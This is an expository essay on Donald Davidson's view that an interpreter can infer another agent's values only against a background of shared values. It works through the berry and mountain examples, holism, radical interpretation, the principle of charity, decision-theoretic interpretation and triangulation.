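# Inferring another agent's values from behaviour, and whether shared values must be assumed first

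## What it takes to read values off behaviour

People work out what others want from their words and actions, usually without noticing. Philosophers of mind and language ask what makes such inferences possible, and whether someone who shared none of another agent's values could make them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought that nobody could. In "Expressing Evaluations", a 1984 lecture included in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he argued that we learn what another agent values only by finding objects common to both of us and taking the other's responses to them as basically similar to our own. He accepted that people disagree about values, but held that they can do so only against a background of agreement.

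### Choice, preference and desire

Davidson used the word "evaluation" very broadly, to cover wanting, desiring, cherishing and holding something to be right or obligatory, along with the negative and comparative versions of these attitudes (2004, p. 20). A value in this sense is any attitude for or against something, so a fondness for raspberries and the conviction that one ought to keep promises are both values. People can have a value without voicing it, and they often voice one without using an evaluative word, as when someone praises a Camembert by saying that it is ripe.

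Desires and beliefs are both propositional attitudes, that is, attitudes towards something being the case. The same proposition can be the object of either. A person can want poverty to be eradicated without believing that it has been, or believe that it has been without ever having cared.

Preference relates an agent to two alternatives, one of which the agent wants more than the other. Davidson (p. 26) treats it as the fundamental form of desire, partly because it is often much clearer that one thing is better than another than that either is desirable, and partly because preference is strongly connected with choice. Agents reveal their preferences by choosing, but they never have occasion to act on many of them. Someone may prefer red berries to blue, for example, and live where neither grows. A record of every choice an agent ever made would therefore still give only a sample of what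 the agent prefers.

### The stranger and the berries

An interpreter is anyone who attributes beliefs, values and meanings to another agent on the basis of evidence. Suppose an interpreter watches a stranger at a hedge where red and blue berries grow side by side. The stranger fills a basket with red berries and picks no blue ones, and at least five explanations fit this behaviour.

| What the stranger wants | What the stranger believes |
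|---|---|
| Something sweet to eat | The red berries are the sweeter ones |
| Bait for catching birds | Birds come to the red berries |
| To stay well | The blue berries are poisonous |
| To respect a neighbour's property | The blue berries belong to the neighbour |
| To make an enemy ill | The red berries are poisonous |

Watching the stranger at the hedge gives no reason to favour one row over another. The stranger who fears poison may think the blue berries look delicious, and the stranger with an enemy may not like berries at all. Each desire in the left-hand column leads to picking the red berries only when combined with a suitable belief. A stranger who loves sweet things would pick the blue berries if they believed those were sweeter.

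Davidson described the general pattern in the 1960s. We explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire, and he called the pair the agent's "primary reason". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, I flip a switch because I want the light on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on. Two further points in the same article make the interpreter's position at the hedge worse than the table suggests. First, a single action fits many descriptions and is intentional only under some of them. By flipping the switch I also alert a prowler in the bushes, which I did not mean to do. Similarly, the stranger who picks the red berries also leaves the blue ones and perhaps deprives the local thrushes of food, and the movement of a hand does not show which of these the stranger intended. Second, an agent may have several reasons for an action and act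 on only one of them. The stranger could like sweet things and also need bait. On Davidson's account, the reason that counts is the one that caused the action, and an onlooker cannot identify it by examining the basket more closely.

Davidson's example on page 27 makes the difficulty exact. A climber wants to see into the next valley and can climb one of two mountains. K1 is the easier climb but may not give the view, while K2 is harder and certainly will. The best outcome, climbing K1 and seeing the valley, has a value of 1. The worst, climbing K1 and seeing nothing, has a value of 0, and climbing K2 has some value *v* in between. If the climber thinks K1 will give the view with probability *p*, climbing K1 is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The climber therefore chooses K1 if *p* is greater than *v*.

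In Davidson's case *v* is one half, so the climber takes K1 if success seems likelier than failure. Someone who knows that the values are spaced like this can run the reasoning backwards and learn from the ascent what the climber believes. Someone who knew the belief could equally learn something about the values. But an observer who knows neither learns only that *p* exceeds *v*. A climber with *p* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8 is nearly sure of the view and hardly minds a hard climb. A climber with *p* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.1 expects to be disappointed and goes up K1 anyway, because K2, view and all, is barely better than a wasted easy walk. Both go up K1. (A long series of choices does better than one, at least if the agent is consistent, and there are formal results on how much better.)

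### Why watching for longer does not settle it

The interpreter could keep watching, but using what the stranger does next as evidence requires further claims about what the stranger believes and wants. Eating a handful of the red berries would ordinarily be evidence for the sweet tooth, but not if the stranger is taking them as medicine or testing them before using them as bait. If the stranger baits a snare, this supports the second row, provided the stranger believes that snares catch birds.

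Davidson calls this predicament holism. On page 35, Davidson says that what we can fairly treat as evidence for any one propositional attitude counts as evidence only given untested assumptions about the others. More observation narrows the set of combinations that fit, but it never establishes one attitude without assumptions about the others, as a starting point for inferring the rest.

The interpreter cannot get round this with a general law connecting wants to acts either. Davidson's example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, is the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. This resembles a law of physics, but its conditions are not ones we can check independently in advance, as we can check whether a body is falling in a vacuum. To judge whether the man wants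 the omelette, or whether some other desire is stronger, we must already attribute many attitudes to him, and what he then does about the omelette is part of our evidence for those attitudes.

So far holism is a claim about evidence, and the berry example makes it hard to reject. Davidson also held a stronger version about what attitudes are. In "The Problem of Objectivity" (1995, pp. 11–16), he argues that what a thought is depends partly on its relations to other thoughts. Seeking out sunny places and drying things in the light is not enough for a creature to believe that the sun is shining, since one could easily build a machine that did the same. To have the belief, the creature must have some grasp of what the sun is and what shining is, and that takes many other beliefs. Desires depend on beliefs in a similar way. We would not want money unless we believed that it would get us things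 we need or value. By the same reasoning, the stranger who wants something sweet must have some beliefs about sweet things and where to find them.

Michael Dummett objected to this stronger version. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he argued that if meanings are holistic, a learner would seem to have to master a whole language at once, whereas people plainly learn piecemeal. Jerry Fodor opposed holism because he wanted to defend a certain kind of scientific approach to the mind. Part of Davidson's answer is that holism does not make everything change whenever anything does. If one passenger on an aeroplane changes seats, every object on board stands in a new relation to the plane's centre of gravity, but a single compensating move restores the old relations. He adds that two people can think alike if their states of mind are similar enough, though not identical, for each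 to interpret the other. That seems a good answer to the worry that holism would make minds incomparable, but a weaker one to Dummett's objection, which is about how anyone starts learning a language. The difficulty at the hedge depends only on the version about evidence, so a reader who sides with Fodor still has to face it.

### Asking the stranger

Asking a stranger what they value works well enough if the interpreter shares their language, but then the interpreter already knows a great deal about the stranger's beliefs and meanings, and how anyone comes to know such things is what we are trying to explain. If they don't share a language, the stranger's answer is one more piece of behaviour to explain, and it adds the meaning of the words as a third unknown, alongside the stranger's beliefs and values.

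W. V. O. Quine, who had taught Davidson at Harvard, described the purest form of this problem in 1960 and called it radical translation. A field linguist has to translate a language with no known connection to any other, without a dictionary or a bilingual guide. A rabbit runs by and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a tentative translation and tests it by saying the word in other situations and noting whether speakers assent or dissent. Quine argued that such evidence can never single out one correct translation. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and a translator can keep any of these readings by adjusting how other expressions are translated. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes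 the result as a sceptical one, that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right.

Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) starts from the same situation as Quine's but aims at more. Quine's linguist matches foreign sentences with sentences in the linguist's own language, while Davidson's interpreter states the conditions under which the foreign sentences are true and works out the speaker's beliefs at the same time. Davidson also gives slightly more evidence to the interpreter, who can recognise that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. Holding a sentence true depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and Davidson calls it a "vector of two forces" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*). In the berry problem, desire and belief similarly combine to produce the filled basket. "Expressing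 Evaluations" puts the two problems together. Its interpreter starts from an agent's preference that one uninterpreted sentence be true rather than another, and has to recover meanings, beliefs and values from such preferences. Davidson intends the procedure to show what structure attitudes must have for interpretation to be possible, and says more than once that nobody actually gets to know people this way.

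Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain at the end of interpretation, but he thought it as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same temperatures with different numbers. Even if he was right, the comparison does not apply to the rows of the berry table, because they describe people with different values. Someone who wants bait and someone who wants a treat will act differently when there are no birds about, and the interpreter has not yet found out which of them is at the hedge.

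### The principle of charity

With too many unknowns, the interpreter has to hold something fixed. Davidson proposed holding belief steady, as far as possible, while working out meaning. To do this, the interpreter follows the principle of charity, which requires finding the speaker largely consistent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. Quine and Davidson took the idea from Neil Wilson, and Davidson also calls it "rational accommodation" (page 35). It requires the interpreter both to look for logical coherence among the speaker's attitudes and to treat the speaker's simplest beliefs as mostly true beliefs about the things in the shared surroundings that cause them.

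Davidson thought that an interpreter cannot give up the presumption that the other person makes sense and is mostly right about plain matters. This principle of charity has nothing to do with kindness. Davidson sometimes described it as maximising agreement, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that formulation misleading, and the principle does not require agreement at any cost. If a stranger grew up where all blue berries are deadly, the charitable interpretation is that they falsely believe the harmless blue berries in front of them are deadly too. The interpreter can withdraw any particular attribution like this one if it turns out to be wrong.

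At the hedge, charity about beliefs narrows down the explanations but doesn't settle on one. Suppose the interpreter has tried both kinds of berry and found that both are harmless and the red ones are sweeter. Without some special history, the two rows about poison now look unlikely, because each attributes a mistake to the stranger. But the stranger could still have a sweet tooth or want the berries as bait, since red berries may well be sweet and attractive to birds, and the stranger may well know this. To decide between these explanations, the interpreter must either observe more behaviour or assume something about what the stranger is likely to want. The obvious assumption is that the stranger likes what the interpreter likes. Early statements of charity were mainly about belief. The distinctive step in "Expressing Evaluations" is to extend charity to values, which is much more contentious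 because it is not obvious what would make a liking for berries correct, in the way that facts about the berries make a belief about them true.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Values must be shared" can mean at least three things, and an argument that establishes one of them may do nothing for the others.

The weakest claim is that shared values are a useful starting guess. The interpreter likes sweet things, assumes that the stranger does too, and drops the assumption when the stranger takes out the snare. Nobody need dispute this claim, since it is only about what tends to work. It would be less plausible among agents whose tastes regularly differed from the interpreter's. Another starting guess might also work as well or better, such as one based on what the stranger's neighbours are known to like.

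A stronger claim is that an interpreter who shares none of a stranger's values can never find out what the stranger values, however long they watch. The claim allows that the stranger may still value something. One clear case of an interpreter who learned an agent's values without sharing any of them would refute it, whereas the use of shared values as a starting guess could hold up despite any number of such cases.

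The constitutive claim is the strongest version of the view that shared values must be assumed. It holds that a creature with no values in common with us would have no values at all, and its movements would no more express a preference than the rolling of a stone does. Failing to understand such a creature would not count against the claim. An opponent has to make the case that the creature has values and that it shares none of them with us.

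Davidson moves through all three within a page or so. He introduces charity as a "policy", then says on page 36 that it is "the only policy available if we want to understand other people", then that we might do better not to call it a policy. He sees it as expressing the fact that creatures with thoughts, values and speech "necessarily share their leading values with us", which is "built into the concepts of belief, desire, and meaning". On page 37 he says that a creature we could not in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values is one "without what we mean by 'thoughts'". The word "leading" matters because he asks only for enough agreement to give our differences a point, though he does not say how much that is.

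Moving from what we can know about an agent's values to what values it has requires a further premise, because many things exist that nobody is in a position to find out, and an alien set of values might be among them. Marcia Cavell, who edited the volume and was married to Davidson, supplies this premise on page xvi of her introduction, while summarising a related essay on comparing the values of different people. She writes that we have no concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like apart from the one we use in interpreting each other. If that is right, values that no interpreter could discover do not exist. If it is wrong, then even if Davidson has shown that we must share values with everyone we understand, there could still be agents whose values we will never know.

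## Davidson's argument for a common framework

The interpreter at the hedge needs evidence that she can collect before she knows what the stranger believes, wants or means. In "Expressing Evaluations" (pp. 29–31), Davidson proposes that she use preferences between sentences. The stranger would rather that one sentence of their own language were true than another, and the interpreter can learn this without being able to translate either. She can record which sentence the stranger prefers without knowing whether the preference has to do with berries, the weather or the neighbours.

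Sentences suit this purpose because people can hear them uttered, and because they are at least as finely divided as the propositions they express, so the tally will not lump together things that the stranger keeps apart. Davidson accepts that the tally already involves psychology, since preferring a sentence to be true is a propositional attitude. He claims that an interpreter who starts from this one simple attitude, without knowing its content, could in theory arrive at graded beliefs, values of measurable strength and an interpretation of the whole language. He called the account a unified theory of thought, meaning and action. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1980) report in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala* that he gave a series of lectures on it in Uppsala.

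### Why desire comes before belief

In Davidson's earlier essays, the interpreter began from belief, using the sentences that a speaker holds true. In 1984 he has the interpreter begin from desire, because someone who knows enough about a person's desires can work out what the person believes, but nobody can work out desires from beliefs (p. 26). He thinks preferences already contain graded beliefs, which an interpreter can extract. He also thinks belief and desire are equally causes of action, so he is not repeating Hume's view that the passions move us and reason only steers.

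The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed, in an essay published in 1931, that a long enough series of choices can separate belief from value, provided the agent's preferences are consistent. The single choice in the example of the two mountains could not do this, because the ascent of K1 revealed only that *p* exceeds *v*. Ramsey used choices alone to find an event that the agent thinks exactly as likely as not (p. 153). Suppose the climber prefers wine to chocolate, and take some event that the climber does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. One wager gives wine on heads and chocolate on tails, and another gives the reverse. The climber would prefer the first wager if heads seemed more likely and the second if tails did, so a climber who is indifferent between them must assign heads a probability of one half.

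The interpreter can then use the coin to measure values. Any prize that the climber ranks equal to the wager lies halfway in value between chocolate and wine, and the interpreter can keep halving the intervals until the scale is as fine as she likes. She can then return to the choice between the mountains. If *v* is 0.7 and the climber cannot decide between K1 and K2, then *p* is also 0.7.

Many philosophers take results like Ramsey's to show that an agent's choices, if orderly enough, determine the agent's beliefs and desires. Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, doubts this. Elliott sides with David Lewis, who also worked on radical interpretation and argued that choices always leave beliefs and desires underdetermined, even when we add facts about the agent's sensory evidence. If they are right, an interpreter needs more than consistency to get from preferences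 to beliefs. Davidson does add something more, but only after taking consistency as far as he can. He says on page 28 that theories like Ramsey's restrict only the pattern of preferences, not any particular preference.

### Sentences instead of wagers

Ramsey's method cannot be the interpreter's first step, because whoever offers the climber a wager has to describe it. Decision theorists ordinarily assume that they know what the subject takes the options to be, which is a "fatal drawback" for Davidson's purposes (p. 29). He had come across this problem in the laboratory, and Harnay and Rème, in *Davidson*, trace his unified theory back to experiments at Stanford in the 1950s and to what they call the "wording effect". Davidson says in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980, p. 159) that the subject of such an experiment in effect chooses between sentences, and that results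 have repeatedly challenged the experimenter's assumption that she knows what the subject takes them to mean.

Wagers raise a further difficulty, because to accept one, the agent must understand that one thing will bring about another, for instance that climbing K1 may lead to a view of the valley. Davidson sees no satisfactory way for an interpreter to tell that someone has understood such a connection without talking with them, which the interpreter cannot yet do. The coin trick also needs an event that the agent neither likes nor dislikes for its own sake, and whose likelihood the agent considers unrelated to the prize. An experimenter can choose such events, but someone interpreting a stranger's ordinary life has to work with whatever events occur.

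For these reasons Davidson turned to the decision theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory the objects of preference are all propositions, whether they describe actions, events or outcomes, and Davidson replaces these with uninterpreted sentences. An agent can still take a risk, by making one sentence true without knowing which others will be true along with it. In Davidson's example (pp. 161–162), an agent is considering whether to make the sentence "The agent bets one dollar" true, and believes that the bet will pay if the next card is a club. If the agent thinks a club has a probability of one quarter, and assigns a value of 4 to betting and seeing a club and −1 to betting and seeing any other card, the sentence has a desirability of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.25.

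Jeffrey's method determines the agent's beliefs and desires slightly less precisely than Ramsey's does. Two different assignments of probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same preferences if the differences in desirability offset the differences in probability. Davidson thought this appropriate (p. 160) because he expected the same looseness in translation. An interpreter can, within limits, change the meanings she assigns to a speaker's words if she also changes the beliefs she attributes to the speaker to match.

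### Working out a probability from two desires

In this theory, a sentence's desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that the sentence is true, so it shrinks as the agent becomes surer of the sentence. Davidson's example is "I am not struck by a meteor before I finish this paragraph" (p. 32). He would hate it to be false, but he is practically certain that it is true, so he would pay next to nothing to have it confirmed. A tautology such as "Either it will snow tomorrow or it won't" is no news to anyone, so its desirability is 0.

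A sentence S and its negation between them cover every possibility. If we weight the desirability of each by its probability, the two must therefore add up to the desirability of a tautology:

P(S) × des(S) + P(not-S) × des(not-S) = 0

Because the two probabilities add up to 1, we can solve for the probability of S:

P(S) = −des(not-S) / (des(S) − des(not-S))

On the same page Davidson compares the sentences "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" and "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". He says he may want both to be true equally, in this sense of wanting, although it would be enormously worse if the first were false. He gives no numbers, but some are easy to supply.

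| Sentence | Desirability if true | Desirability if false | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no nuclear war tomorrow | 1 | −999 | 999 / 1000 = 0.999 |
| I find a quarter in the street tomorrow | 1 | −0.001 | 0.001 / 1.001 ≈ 0.001 |

An agent who is almost sure of peace can sensibly rank it level with a quarter, because hearing that peace will last adds very little, while the quarter would be a small, unexpected pleasure. The difference appears in the column for falsity. Learning that there will be a war would be a catastrophe, but learning that there will be no quarter changes hardly anything, because the agent never counted on one.

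The interpreter starts with only the agent's rankings, not these numbers. If the agent ranks two sentences level, and both above a tautology, then the one whose negation the agent ranks lower is the more probable (p. 164). With enough comparisons of this kind, she can construct a scale, at least if the agent's language is rich enough. The choice of unit makes no difference, since multiplying every desirability in the table by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the agent does not care whether a sentence is true, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, so she cannot work out the sentence's probability from it alone. She has to combine it with sentences that the agent does care about, just as a bet makes the next card matter to someone who would otherwise not care about it.

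### Finding "not both"

Davidson himself points out a problem with this procedure (p. 33). To use the formula, the interpreter has to recognise which sentence is the negation of S and recognise at least one tautology. But she cannot yet translate any of the stranger's words, including the word for "not".

His solution relies on a consequence of the first equation. Two weighted desirabilities can add up to 0 only if one is positive and the other negative, or if both are 0. So a sentence and its negation can never both rank above a tautology or both rank below one. The interpreter can look for this pattern in the agent's preferences without knowing what any of the sentences mean.

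She looks for it by testing expressions that join two sentences into a third. She hopes to find that the expression under test, O, means "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke, because she can build every other truth-functional connective from it. If O does mean "not both", then S O S means "not both S and S", or simply "not S", and (S O T) O (S O T) means "S and T". She can also build tautologies. If X is any compound T O U, then X O (X O X) means "not both X and not-X", which is true whatever X is.

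The test has several parts. The agent must be indifferent between S O T and T O S for every pair of sentences. Whenever S ranks above X O (X O X), S O S must not rank above it as well, and whenever S ranks below it, S O S must not rank below it as well. Finally, the agent must not be indifferent between all the sentences of the form S O S. (The test is on page 163, in the 1980 essay. The version printed on page 33 has some of the preferences the wrong way round, so that "not both" itself would fail.)

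Other connectives fail the test. If O meant "and", S O S would be equivalent to S, and X O (X O X) would be equivalent to "T and U". The test would then require that whenever S ranks above "T and U", S does not rank above "T and U", which is impossible for an agent who prefers any sentence to another. If O meant "if and only if", every sentence of the form S O S would be a tautology, and the agent would be indifferent between them all. If O meant "neither … nor", X O (X O X) would be a contradiction, and Davidson assumes that nobody can choose a logically false sentence (p. 161). Once the interpreter has identified the connective that means "not both", she can translate the stranger's words for "not", "and" and "or", and work out a probability and a desirability for every sentence on her list.

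No actual stranger would pass the test. It requires settled preferences about sentences in which two other sentences occur three times each, and it treats logically equivalent sentences as equally desirable even when the agent has not noticed the equivalence. This is one of three problems that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. They argue that an interpreter who relies on existing decision theories either ends up with more than one interpretation, has a method that does not apply to ordinary agents, or uses information she could not have. Their target is the claim that the physical facts settle what people believe, want and mean. Davidson does not promise to derive preferences from physics, so the problem of inaccessible information is less serious for him than for someone who does.

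Davidson grants much of the complaint about ordinary agents. In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995, p. 126), he says theories of this kind would be true only of perfect logicians. He also thinks that real people come close enough to the pattern for us to interpret them, and that as someone's rationality fades, so does our ability to say exactly what they think (p. 28). This seems a fair reply if the procedure is only meant to show how beliefs, desires and meanings depend on one another, but not if anyone proposed to use it. *Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation* (2014) treats the theory as failing even on its own terms, because it tries and fails to explain how assigning numbers to attitudes is related to assigning them propositions, and builds a rival account on Leonard Savage's decision theory.

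### How surroundings give sentences their content

The interpreter now knows how likely the stranger thinks each sentence is to be true, and how much the stranger wants it to be true. She understands the logical words but still doesn't know what the sentences are about. She could know that the stranger is 90 per cent sure a sentence is true, and dreads that it is, without knowing whether it concerns wolves or taxes.

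To find out, she watches what makes the probabilities change. Suppose the stranger gives a high probability to a certain sentence when, and only when, it is raining nearby. The interpreter guesses that the sentence means that it is raining, and she will drop the guess if later evidence goes against it. The degrees of belief help her (p. 34), because a downpour in the open should push the probability close to 1, while rain the stranger can barely make out should raise it by less. If another sentence seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof, then coming to believe it should make the stranger more confident that it is raining. For words further from anything observable, the interpreter relies mainly on such connections between sentences, learning what a theoretical sentence means largely by learning what the stranger counts as evidence for it.

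She also looks for patterns to work out how the sentences are put together. Someone who accepts "*a* is identical to *b*" and "*a* is ripe" will normally accept "*b* is ripe" too, so the word for identity should be easy to spot (p. 165). The finished interpretation is a theory of when each sentence is true. For example, it will include the claim that an utterance of a certain sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready.

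The stranger's desires were directed at sentences from the beginning. If the stranger wanted a sentence to be true, and the interpreter learns that the sentence means that it is raining, she also learns that the stranger wanted rain. According to Davidson (p. 35), the contents of beliefs, desires and sentences emerge together, and only at the end of interpretation.

In following this procedure, she has assumed that the stranger is consistent by her own standards of logic and preference, and that rain leads the stranger to believe it is raining, as it does her. She has not assumed that the stranger shares her liking for rain or anything else.

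### The premises on page 36

Davidson brings in shared values two pages later, in a single sentence of "Expressing Evaluations". Written out as separate steps, the argument is this:

1. The objects of an agent's beliefs and values are what cause them.
2. So an interpreter can find out what those objects are only by identifying objects common to herself and the agent.
3. She must also take what those objects cause the agent to think and want as basically similar to what they cause her to think and want.
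4. So the only way of knowing another agent's values builds on a common framework.

The causal premise is easiest to accept for simple beliefs about the surroundings. Davidson himself limits it to the "plainest" cases when he introduces it for belief, and he also has to explain which of a belief's many causes the belief is about. The premise is harder to accept for values, because people often want what is not there. A farmer in a drought wants rain, but rain did not cause the want. The procedure with sentences can handle this case, because rain on other occasions has given the sentence "It is raining" its content, and the farmer now wants that sentence to be true. But then the connection between the sentence and rain comes from belief. The farmer's want gets its object from the sentence, so the interpreter can identify that object without wanting rain herself.

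If we grant that an interpreter must find common objects, it follows that she and the stranger must both be able to respond to the berries, but not that both must like them. One person can look at the berries with delight while another looks at the same berries with disgust.

The argument moves from shared objects to shared values in premise 3, with the words "and want". The corresponding claim about thinking is already well supported by this stage. If rain regularly causes the stranger to hold a sentence true, and the interpreter translates it as "It is raining", she thereby credits the stranger with a belief that she would have in the same place. Attributing shared wants is less direct, because knowing that the berries caused a reaction does not tell her whether the stranger liked or loathed them. Davidson opens the paragraph with "As with belief, so with desire or evaluation", and on that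 page he relies on the parallel without arguing for it separately.

In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer distinguishes two demands of charity, coherence among an agent's attitudes and correspondence between those attitudes and the surroundings. Correspondence means that the agent generally believes what the interpreter would believe in similar circumstances, and generally wants what she would want. Lillehammer notes a difference between the two cases. Features of the world cause our simple beliefs and give them their content, but on Davidson's view nothing distinctively evaluative in the world does the same for desires. The desirability of berries, for example, is not a further thing, besides the berries, that the interpreter and the stranger could both find.

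Davidson's "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986, pp. 69–73), published two years after the lecture, contains an argument that would help to fill the gap. An interpreter can use only her own sentences to say what somebody else thinks, which he compares elsewhere with using numbers to keep track of lengths (p. 129). But her sentences get their content from the part they play in her own "thoughts and feelings and behavior" (p. 73). If she uses one of them to specify a stranger's attitude, that attitude ought to play a similar part in the stranger's life. The part a sentence plays in her own life includes what she values, so a good interpretation cannot leave her values out.

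The argument from the role of sentences supports some sharing of values, but how much seems to depend on how closely a concept is tied to wanting or avoiding the thing it applies to. Suppose the interpreter translates one of the stranger's sentences as "I am in agony", and then finds that the stranger ranks it above almost every other sentence and takes trouble to make it true. She would have good reason to suspect the translation, and the reason would be about values. The argument is less convincing for "There are blue berries on this bush", because she could discover that the stranger cannot stand blue berries without doubting that the sentence is about them.

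The conclusion refers to a common framework, which Davidson explains more fully in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995, p. 50), an essay that goes on to argue that judgements of value are objectively true or false. The framework consists of the norms that one person correctly interprets another as sharing. His clearest example comes from logic. If the stranger accepts a compound sentence when, and only when, they accept each of its parts, the interpreter has no better translation for the connecting word than "and". By translating it that way, she makes the stranger agree with her about how "and" works. She could not later discover that the stranger has unusual views about it, because she based the translation on the stranger's having the usual ones. In general, Davidson says, the more basic a norm is to making sense of an agent, the less content there is in the idea that we disagree with the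 agent about it. That may well be right about "and". To extend it to values, he needs to show that some values are as basic to making sense of people as the rules for "and" are.

### Consistency and agreement

In the 1986 essay, Davidson also describes how values enter into interpretation in practice. He says on page 72 that when we attribute beliefs to people, we are under pressure to make those beliefs consistent and to match them to what we ourselves take to be true. When we attribute preferences, we are under pressure to make them consistent and to match them to our own preferences.

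Consistency is the more familiar of the two. Suppose the stranger at the hedge seems to prefer red berries to blue, blue to yellow, and yellow to red. An interpreter will look for another explanation before concluding that these preferences are circular. The stranger may have changed their mind during the afternoon, or there may have been more than three options (perhaps the yellow berries were ripe on one occasion and not on the other). Davidson thinks the interpreter is right to do this, because circular preferences are hard to understand as preferences. She may still have to accept that they are circular, but then it will be harder to say what the stranger wants.

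Other things being equal, the interpreter presumes that similar causes lead to similar evaluations in the stranger and in herself, so a stranger who eats sweet berries as she would is probably enjoying them. Davidson says other considerations often override this presumption. He allows that preferences may be able to depart further than beliefs from what we count as rational, and he thinks disagreement about general principles is usually harder to make sense of than disagreement about a particular act. The limits on intelligible disagreement are vague, and they do not rule out any single attitude as unintelligible.

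The two pressures can come into conflict, and he describes what happens when they do. An interpreter may have to translate a sentence that the other person believes and is glad of by a sentence that she believes and hates. Suppose that everything she has learned about the stranger's language says that a certain sentence means that the thrushes are starving. The stranger accepts the sentence and wants it to be true. She could restore agreement by deciding that it means that the thrushes are thriving. But then she would have to revise her translations of "thrush" or "starving" wherever else they occur, and the stranger would come out holding a great many strange beliefs about birds. It is better to conclude that the stranger wants the thrushes to starve, and to ask why. (Perhaps they eat the berries.)

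Cases like this show how much room Davidson leaves for real differences. The interpreter and the stranger match only to a degree, and he denies on page 36 that this involves pretending or assuming that they agree. He would not count the starving thrushes as evidence against him, because the interpreter reached her conclusion by relying on agreement nearly everywhere else. That reply is fair for the thrushes, but she relied mostly on shared beliefs. She had to share the stranger's view of what thrushes are and what happens to animals without food, but it is harder to say which of the stranger's values she had to share.

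Davidson insists that the presumption of agreement is a necessary condition of correct interpretation, not an empirical claim or an assumption made "for the sake of science" (p. 72). Nobody can therefore support or refute it by counting alone how often people like the same things. It has to rest on an account of what interpreting somebody involves, and for values that account depends mainly on premise 3.

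### Kindness and other people's shoes

Davidson distinguishes charity's pressure towards agreement from advice to think well of people (pp. 72–73). We can choose whether to view others with imaginative sympathy and whether to look for generous interpretations of their motives, but only after we have used charity to make sense of most of what they believe and want.

Charity can lead to a very unflattering interpretation. Suppose the stranger believes that the red berries are deadly, has held a grudge against an enemy for years, and asks when that enemy eats supper. An interpreter who is charitable in Davidson's sense will conclude that the stranger means to poison the enemy, because that makes the most sense of what the stranger says and does, even though a kinder interpreter might insist that the berries are bait. The charitable interpreter doesn't approve of the plan, but she understands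 it partly because she and the stranger agree that being poisoned is bad for the victim. If the stranger thought poison was good for people, giving it to an enemy would be baffling.

To apply charity, the interpreter uses her own sentences, with the role they have in her own life, to say what the stranger thinks. She does not imagine being the stranger. Davidson finds the question "What would I prefer if I were you?" unintelligible, because the answer could be whatever I prefer now or whatever you prefer now, and nothing decides between them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had remarked that such questions have this problem, and Davidson illustrates it by jokingly asking whether, if he were Mozart, he would have written *The Magic Flute* or Mozart would have been a philosopher. Saying that the interpreter puts the stranger in her shoes is a little closer to Davidson's method, though he warns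 that this too is misleading if taken seriously.

A few pages earlier, Davidson remarks that the errors we can most easily allow for are those we might have made in the other person's shoes (p. 69). The two passages are compatible if being in someone's shoes means something different in each. The earlier passage is about someone who fails to notice a dog on a dark night. An interpreter can ask what she would have noticed from that spot in that light, because she keeps her own beliefs and preferences. But she can't sensibly ask what she would prefer in the other person's place if she must also adopt that person's preferences, because none of her own would remain to determine the answer.

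### A creature without thoughts

On the last page of "Expressing Evaluations", Davidson says that finding common ground is "not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it". If we understand someone's words, the common ground must already be there. He thinks we tend to miss this because we usually know someone's language before we start talking to them. This gives us what he calls the illusion that we could use the language to find out whether they share any of our basic values, and might learn that they share none.

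Davidson's strongest conclusion is that a creature we could not understand in our own terms, even in principle, has no thoughts at all. The four steps on page 36 are not enough to establish this, because they are about how an interpreter comes to know what someone values. He also needs the premise that Cavell supplies, which ties what beliefs and desires are to what interpretation can find.

Even with that premise, the conclusion covers only a creature that we cannot understand in terms of beliefs, values and communication taken together. A creature opaque to us in all these ways would give us very little reason to say that it had thoughts. The conclusion does not cover a creature that notices the same rain and berries as we do, reasons as we do, and talks about what it sees, but wants nothing that we want. An interpreter who followed the procedure with sentences could learn how likely this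 creature thought it was to rain, and how much it would welcome the rain. Davidson has to say that she could never learn this unless the creature shared some of her values, but the procedure he describes on pages 30 to 34 does not show where she would get stuck.

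## Finding the object that both parties respond to

Before Davidson's interpreter can say what the stranger wants, she has to find objects that cause responses in both of them (p. 36). This is difficult even though she and the stranger are standing at the same hedge, because the hedge is only one of many causes of what the stranger does, and each berry on it has many features, any of which the stranger could be after.

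### Two people watching television

Davidson's method for picking out the object is triangulation. Two people talking about something nearby respond to it in roughly the same way, and each also responds to the other's response. If we trace each response back through its causes, the two causal chains meet at the thing they are talking about. Davidson thought this was how thoughts came to have objects, and that someone who had never communicated with anybody could have no thoughts.

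*Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (Ludwig, 2020) discusses Claudine Verheggen's defence of this idea, the subject of her book with Robert Myers. One difficulty is that two people's reactions share too many causes. When two people watch television together, the light in front of the screen causes both their reactions, but so do the television set, the signal in the cable box and, further back, the Big Bang. Davidson suggested that the object is the nearest cause the two reactions share. Here that would be the light, which isn't usually what people watching television talk about.

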